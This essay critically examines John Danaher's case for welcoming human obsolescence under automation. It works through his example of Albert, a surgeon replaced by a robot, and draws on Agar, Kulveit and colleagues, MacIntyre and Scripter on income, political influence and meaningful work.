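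The philosopher Nicholas Agar, as Danaher summarises his 2019 book *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy*, proposes a "social economy" for human workers alongside a digital economy that doesn't need them. People who want to be useful could still be useful. But if machines could do the same work more cheaply, someone would have to keep paying extra for humans, and competition would put pressure on that arrangement too.

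Danaher prefers to accept obsolescence and build a culture in which it does little harm, which has the advantage of not requiring anyone to halt technology. He admits that this approach has its own collective action problem but doesn't explain it. Presumably people who stopped competing while their neighbours carried on would risk losing income and opportunities, so few would want to go first.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from similar pressures but fear a different outcome. They expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose to companies that let AI decide, and states to face the same pressure from their rivals. As this happens, people who are no longer needed may lose their influence over the economy and the government.

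Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, work and fight in the army. Even a dictator needs human police, who might refuse an order. They compare a future state that lives off AI profits to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar revenues and can be less attentive to their people. A basic income would not remove the danger, because citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. People might stay comfortable while losing political influence. In the worst case, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

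This harm differs from lost status, which a change of culture could restore because it depends on how people regard one another. Influence depends on what people can do if those in power ignore them. Someone who lives on a basic income and plays chess all day could have everyone's respect. But if the government halved the payment, this person would have no job to strike from, and the government would lose no tax revenue by angering them. Danaher's culture could completely remove the stigma of obsolescence and still leave its members in this position.

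They would still have their votes, which can count for a good deal. Politicians court pensioners, who do little paid work, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Neither case shows how well voting would protect people in a country that needed hardly any of them.

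## Albert the surgeon: the case for welcoming obsolescence

Near the end of his paper, Danaher imagines Albert, who has wanted to be a surgeon since his early teens. Albert trains for twenty years, and just as he finishes, someone builds a surgical robot that vastly outperforms him on every relevant measure. Danaher raises the case as an objection to his own view that people have reason to welcome obsolescence, since Albert seems to have no such reason.

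Danaher gives two arguments for welcoming obsolescence. First, it can free people from standards that others impose on them. Second, a culture built for obsolescence would let people enjoy the benefits of automation without its main drawback. His answer to Albert depends on the second argument.

### Standards worth escaping

The first argument starts from what Danaher calls the contributivist ethos, which values people by what they contribute, above all economically. People who share this outlook suffer when they can no longer contribute, and even before that they compete harder for the remaining chances to do so. But some contributions that societies demand are not worth making. Danaher's example is a physically fit young man in Nazi Germany, who would have faced crushing pressure to serve the regime's military and genocidal aims, even if he disagreed with them. The regime might have left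 an older or less fit man alone because it had no use for him, which would have given him a better chance of living decently.

Danaher says obsolescence helps only if society treats its obsolete members humanely, which he admits "could be a big if". The society in his own example, Nazi Germany, did not meet this condition. The Nazis murdered about 70,000 disabled patients in 1940 and 1941 alone, and their propaganda presented such people as a useless expense. Late in the war they also conscripted men up to the age of sixty into a militia, so the older man in Danaher's example was safe only while the regime had younger men to send. His safety depended on the regime ignoring him, which being useless did not guarantee.

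Danaher also anticipates the objection that Nazi Germany was exceptional and most societies make better demands. He replies that ordinary societies also impose unwelcome standards of beauty, intelligence and fitness, and above all demand that people be employable. People acquire qualifications they don't want and enter careers they don't like, and most cannot opt out because they need the money.

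He had been making a fuller case against work since 2017. In *The Case Against Work*, a 2018 essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, he defines work as activity people do for economic reward or in the hope of it. His "structural badness thesis" is that labour markets in most developed countries have settled into a pattern that is bad for many workers and getting worse, even though each worker and employer may be acting rationally. Employers have a lot of power over their staff, sometimes outside working hours. The insurer Aetna, for example, offered its staff extra pay for showing that they got enough sleep, which it set at eight hours or more. Companies also outsource jobs to contractors, who bear more of the costs and have less security. Work also takes over people's free time, so that they run marathons partly to impress employers.

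In his book chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), Danaher accepts that many people find their work satisfying, and he does not think they are deluded. But he argues that they work within a bad system and that most people could live better without it.

Some standards burden a particular group. Danaher quotes Anne-Thérèse de Lambert, an early eighteenth-century French writer, who observed that old age "liberates us from the tyranny of opinion". He takes her to mean that women could stop living for other people's approval once society no longer judged them by their sexual desirability. He admits that these standards are probably less severe now, but thinks her point applies to other standards too.

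Danaher also argues that even good standards limit people's freedom if others impose them. He draws on the philosopher Brian O'Connor's 2018 book *Idleness*. Immanuel Kant and many later philosophers held that an autonomous person must work hard and develop their talents. O'Connor replies that people who must always satisfy employers, clients and dependants are not living a life of their own choosing, so an idle person may be more autonomous. Danaher hopes that widespread obsolescence would let people live in a "guilt-free state of idleness".

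### Obsolescence or income?

By Danaher's definition, obsolete people cannot meet a standard, but he now writes that for them "external standards are no longer thought to apply". This doesn't follow, because a standard can still apply to someone who fails to meet it, as the pass mark does to a student who fails an exam. As Danaher points out in the 2018 essay, people without work in most countries have to prove that they are looking for it or unfit for it. An unemployed worker whose skills nobody wants may therefore feel more pressure to be employable than someone with a job.

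If software has replaced one bookkeeper, who has no savings, while another is still in demand and has a guaranteed income, only the second can afford to turn down a bad employer, and she has kept her skills. Her freedom comes from money and has nothing to do with obsolescence. Danaher accepts part of this in the 2019 chapter, where he writes that a basic income or something similar is essential to any case for a post-work future. Lambert's freedom had more to do with how other people saw her, but she was also a marquise with a famous Paris salon and did not need their approval to make a living.

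Danaher could reply that a society can hardly pay everyone not to work unless machines do the work. That may be true, but then what the machines produce funds people's freedom, and obsolescence is a side effect.

Obsolescence can give people a freedom that income cannot, which is the freedom to leave a job without guilt. Suppose a surgeon in a town with too few surgeons comes to hate her job. A guaranteed income would let her resign, but her patients would suffer, and she might feel she owed it to them to stay. If a robot could treat them better, she could leave with a clear conscience. Danaher does not give this example, but it fits his phrase "guilt-free" well. However, this surgeon benefits because she wants to leave, and Albert wants to stay.

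### Albert's ambition

Danaher grants that the robot is bad for Albert. But he doubts that the ambition was entirely Albert's own, since Albert chose from the careers his society made available and acceptable. Albert also grew up believing, as most people do, that a successful career is the main route to happiness, but he would have had other routes in another culture.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi makes a related argument about paid work in general in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference* (2018), published by the think tank Autonomy. An adaptive preference is one people form because their circumstances offer them little else.

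This reply to Albert is only partly convincing. Society shapes every ambition, including those people would form in a culture of obsolescence. If social influence made the loss of surgery less serious, it would do the same for whatever Albert might have loved instead. The point about having other routes to meaning is better, because someone with several sources of meaning has more left after losing one. But it mainly helps people who are still growing up, and Albert has already spent twenty years on surgery.

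Albert may also have wanted to heal people, which is a much better aim than the Nazi regime's. If so, he gets some of what he wanted, because the robot gives patients better care, but he loses his own part in their recovery. The first argument therefore gives him little reason to welcome his obsolescence, because it is about escaping standards that a person would be better off without.

Albert may also be more typical than he would have seemed a decade ago. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), estimates from 2013 suggested that automation mostly threatened jobs that people found less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern disappears in estimates from 2023, where the exposed occupations include teachers, therapists and senior executives. The two sets of estimates measure exposure differently, which may explain some of the change.

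Nyholm and Rüther (2023) point out in *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* that automation adds meaning to people's lives only if AI takes over activities they find less meaningful and leaves them the ones they value. Danaher had already conceded in 2019 that it would be "naive" to expect automation to stop at the jobs people dislike.

### A culture of obsolescence

Danaher then asks how Albert would have fared in another culture, which leads to his second argument. He proposes a "culture of obsolescence", in which nobody expects people to meet external standards or values them mainly for their contribution. He assumes that automation can benefit society by providing goods and services more efficiently and to more people. Its major downside would then be making people obsolete, which he assumes is a major problem only in a society that sees obsolescence as a tragedy. He concludes that if people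 welcomed obsolescence, they could have the benefits without the harm. He thinks the argument works whether or not obsolescence is inevitable, but is more persuasive if it is, because the alternative would then be "raging against it in futility".

The assumption about the downside is doubtful. Losing an income hurts however people regard it, and so does losing political influence. Danaher also blames technology for harming people who still have jobs, by making surveillance and insecure contracts easier. In another essay, *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*, he thinks technology is more likely to make many jobs worse than to cause mass redundancy. He calls this "the worst of both worlds". A surgeon who kept her job but spent her days approving a robot's decisions would gain little from a culture that welcomed obsolescence, because she would still have to go to work.

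The harms of obsolescence depend on people's attitudes to different degrees. Shame at being replaced depends on them almost entirely. Albert's grief depends on what he cares about, but that does not make it a mistake, and he could stop grieving only by caring less about surgery.

People also have options besides embracing obsolescence or resisting it in vain. *AI, automation and the lightening of work* discusses the views of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who want companies to develop AI that complements workers, so that people keep their wages and the other benefits of a job. Danaher used to favour a similar approach, using technology to enhance people's abilities so that they could keep up with machines. By 2019 he considered this too uncertain, and too conservative because success might draw people back into work. These are reasons to prefer another option, but they do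 not show that obsolescence is inevitable.

Even if it were, people can accept a loss without welcoming it, as most do with old age. Albert could be glad for the patients and not try to stop the robot, yet still think something bad had happened to him.

### Impossible or hollow?

Danaher considers two objections to such a culture. The first is that people are too attached to the contributivist ethos to give it up. He replies that people already do many things for their own sake, and that most activities have more than one kind of value. A baker may enjoy baking and also need to sell bread. People could keep doing much of what they do now and pay more attention to the enjoyment. In the 2019 chapter he calls this "a cultural reprioritisation" and mentions the amateur sports players who turn up every week with no hope of fame. Their example shows that people can love an activity that serves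 no further purpose. But most of them presumably also have jobs or studies, so it doesn't show that people would be content with only such activities.

The second objection is that the culture would be hollow, because people want to contribute to society and would have to retreat into private life. The 2019 chapter opens with an extreme case, the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young people in Japan who have withdrawn into their homes. Danaher suggests that a demanding culture of work and education may be partly responsible. He defends withdrawing from economic demands to spend more time with family and friends and on game-like activities, though he does not recommend the isolation of the *hikikomori*. People could still master skills and cooperate with one another.

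Danaher draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, whose *After Virtue* (1981) is a central work of modern virtue ethics, to argue that such a life could be rich. MacIntyre distinguishes goods internal to a practice from external goods such as money. A chess player could earn money in many other ways, but can get the satisfactions of good chess only by playing it. Virtues also take their meaning from particular activities, so a person can be a good ballet dancer or a good baker but, on Danaher's reading, cannot be good in general. He concludes that people can "pick any activity" and find goods and virtues in it if they pursue it in the right way. In the 2019 chapter he makes an exception for immoral activities, since an honest torturer is not living a good life.

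MacIntyre is more selective. In *After Virtue* he counts chess and architecture as practices, but not tic-tac-toe or bricklaying. A practice must be a complex, cooperative activity with standards of excellence that people can extend their abilities by trying to meet. This excludes idleness and most drinking but leaves music, chess and many crafts, so Danaher still has plenty of activities to recommend.

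The standards of a practice are a bigger problem for Danaher. MacIntyre thinks that anyone who takes up a practice must accept the authority of its standards and admit to falling short of them. A life devoted to practices is therefore not free of external standards. Danaher could reply that chess players choose to submit to the standards of chess, but Albert chose surgery in much the same way. The appeal to MacIntyre also fits badly with the praise of idleness, since mastering a craft takes years of discipline.

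Surgery is also unlike the crafts Danaher has in mind. Following the sociologist Richard Sennett, Danaher argued in 2019 that outside purposes such as profit tend to distort a craft, so craftspeople would do better without them. This may be true of furniture makers, but a surgeon's skill makes no sense without the outside purpose of helping the patient. Unlike a chess player, Albert cannot go on for the love of it, because his patients would be worse off.

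MacIntyre also requires that an activity make sense within a person's life story and fit the moral tradition of their community. Danaher accepts that people who believe their lives have value only if they contribute, and whose society agrees, are unlikely to find a good life in activities that confirm their obsolescence. A culture of obsolescence would solve this by giving them a different story and a community that supported it. That might work for someone who grew up in the culture, but Albert would have to revise a life story that has been about surgery since his teens.

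### Meaning whacks and meaning wipes

Lucas Scripter, a philosopher in Hong Kong, explains why such a revision may be difficult. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), he responds to Danaher's 2017 article on work and 2019 book. He does not discuss the obsolescence paper, but his argument applies directly to Albert.

Danaher argued in the 2017 article that people can find excellence, community, status and a chance to contribute outside paid work, and that they could often spend their time better there. Scripter grants that these other sources of meaning exist and may be better. He asks whether people who lose their jobs can use them in a transitional period, when many jobs have gone but society still revolves around work.

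One obstacle is that meaning depends on social circumstances, which he calls its embeddedness. He cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employment gives people the organisation and technology they need to contribute much to society and usually lack on their own. He also cites Santiago Mejia, who argues that work structures people's days and marks them as respectable. While others still have jobs, people without one may come to see themselves as failures. The economist Daniel Susskind argues that work matters so much to people only because of how society is currently organised. Scripter agrees, but points out that people who lose their jobs now have to live in that society.

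The other obstacle is what Scripter calls the "thickness" of meaning, the way people build up their sources of meaning over a lifetime. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of "ground projects", which are closely tied to a person's existence and help give their life meaning. People cannot acquire such a project just by deciding to. A designer who loses her job may know that music is worthwhile, but have neither the training nor the interest to find much meaning in it. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem. The attachments that made her old work meaningful may even make it harder to find meaning elsewhere.

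Danaher distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. If self-driving lorries replaced truckers more or less overnight, those who identified with life on the road would suffer both. Either loss can happen without the other. A surgeon who injures her hand suffers a whack, but she can still teach surgery or advise other surgeons. If a craft dies out over a century, the world loses it, but few people need lose it suddenly. Albert suffers both, because his loss is sudden and no other hospital will need him.

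Scripter suspects that a basic income may be necessary, but thinks it would do little about this loss because it replaces only the wage. He is sympathetic to proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI.

Danaher opens by claiming that nothing can make up for some losses of meaning, but his conclusion is more modest. He allows that people can form new identities, though it may take a long time and some may never manage it. He does not estimate how many would fail. His evidence about real job losses, such as Case and Deaton's work on "deaths of despair" in the American working class, mostly concerns losses that AI did not cause. He also accepts that people who have never known work may have nothing to grieve for.

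Danaher could accept nearly all of this, since he already grants that Albert's fate is bad. But Scripter shows that a new culture would come too late for many of the people who most needed it. The telephone operators fared much as Scripter would expect, since society adapted mainly through the next generation. Danaher offers his culture as a way of coping with rapid change, but raising people in it would take at least a generation. If robots instead replaced surgeons over forty years, medical schools could gradually admit fewer students and working surgeons could reach retirement, so few people would end up like Albert.
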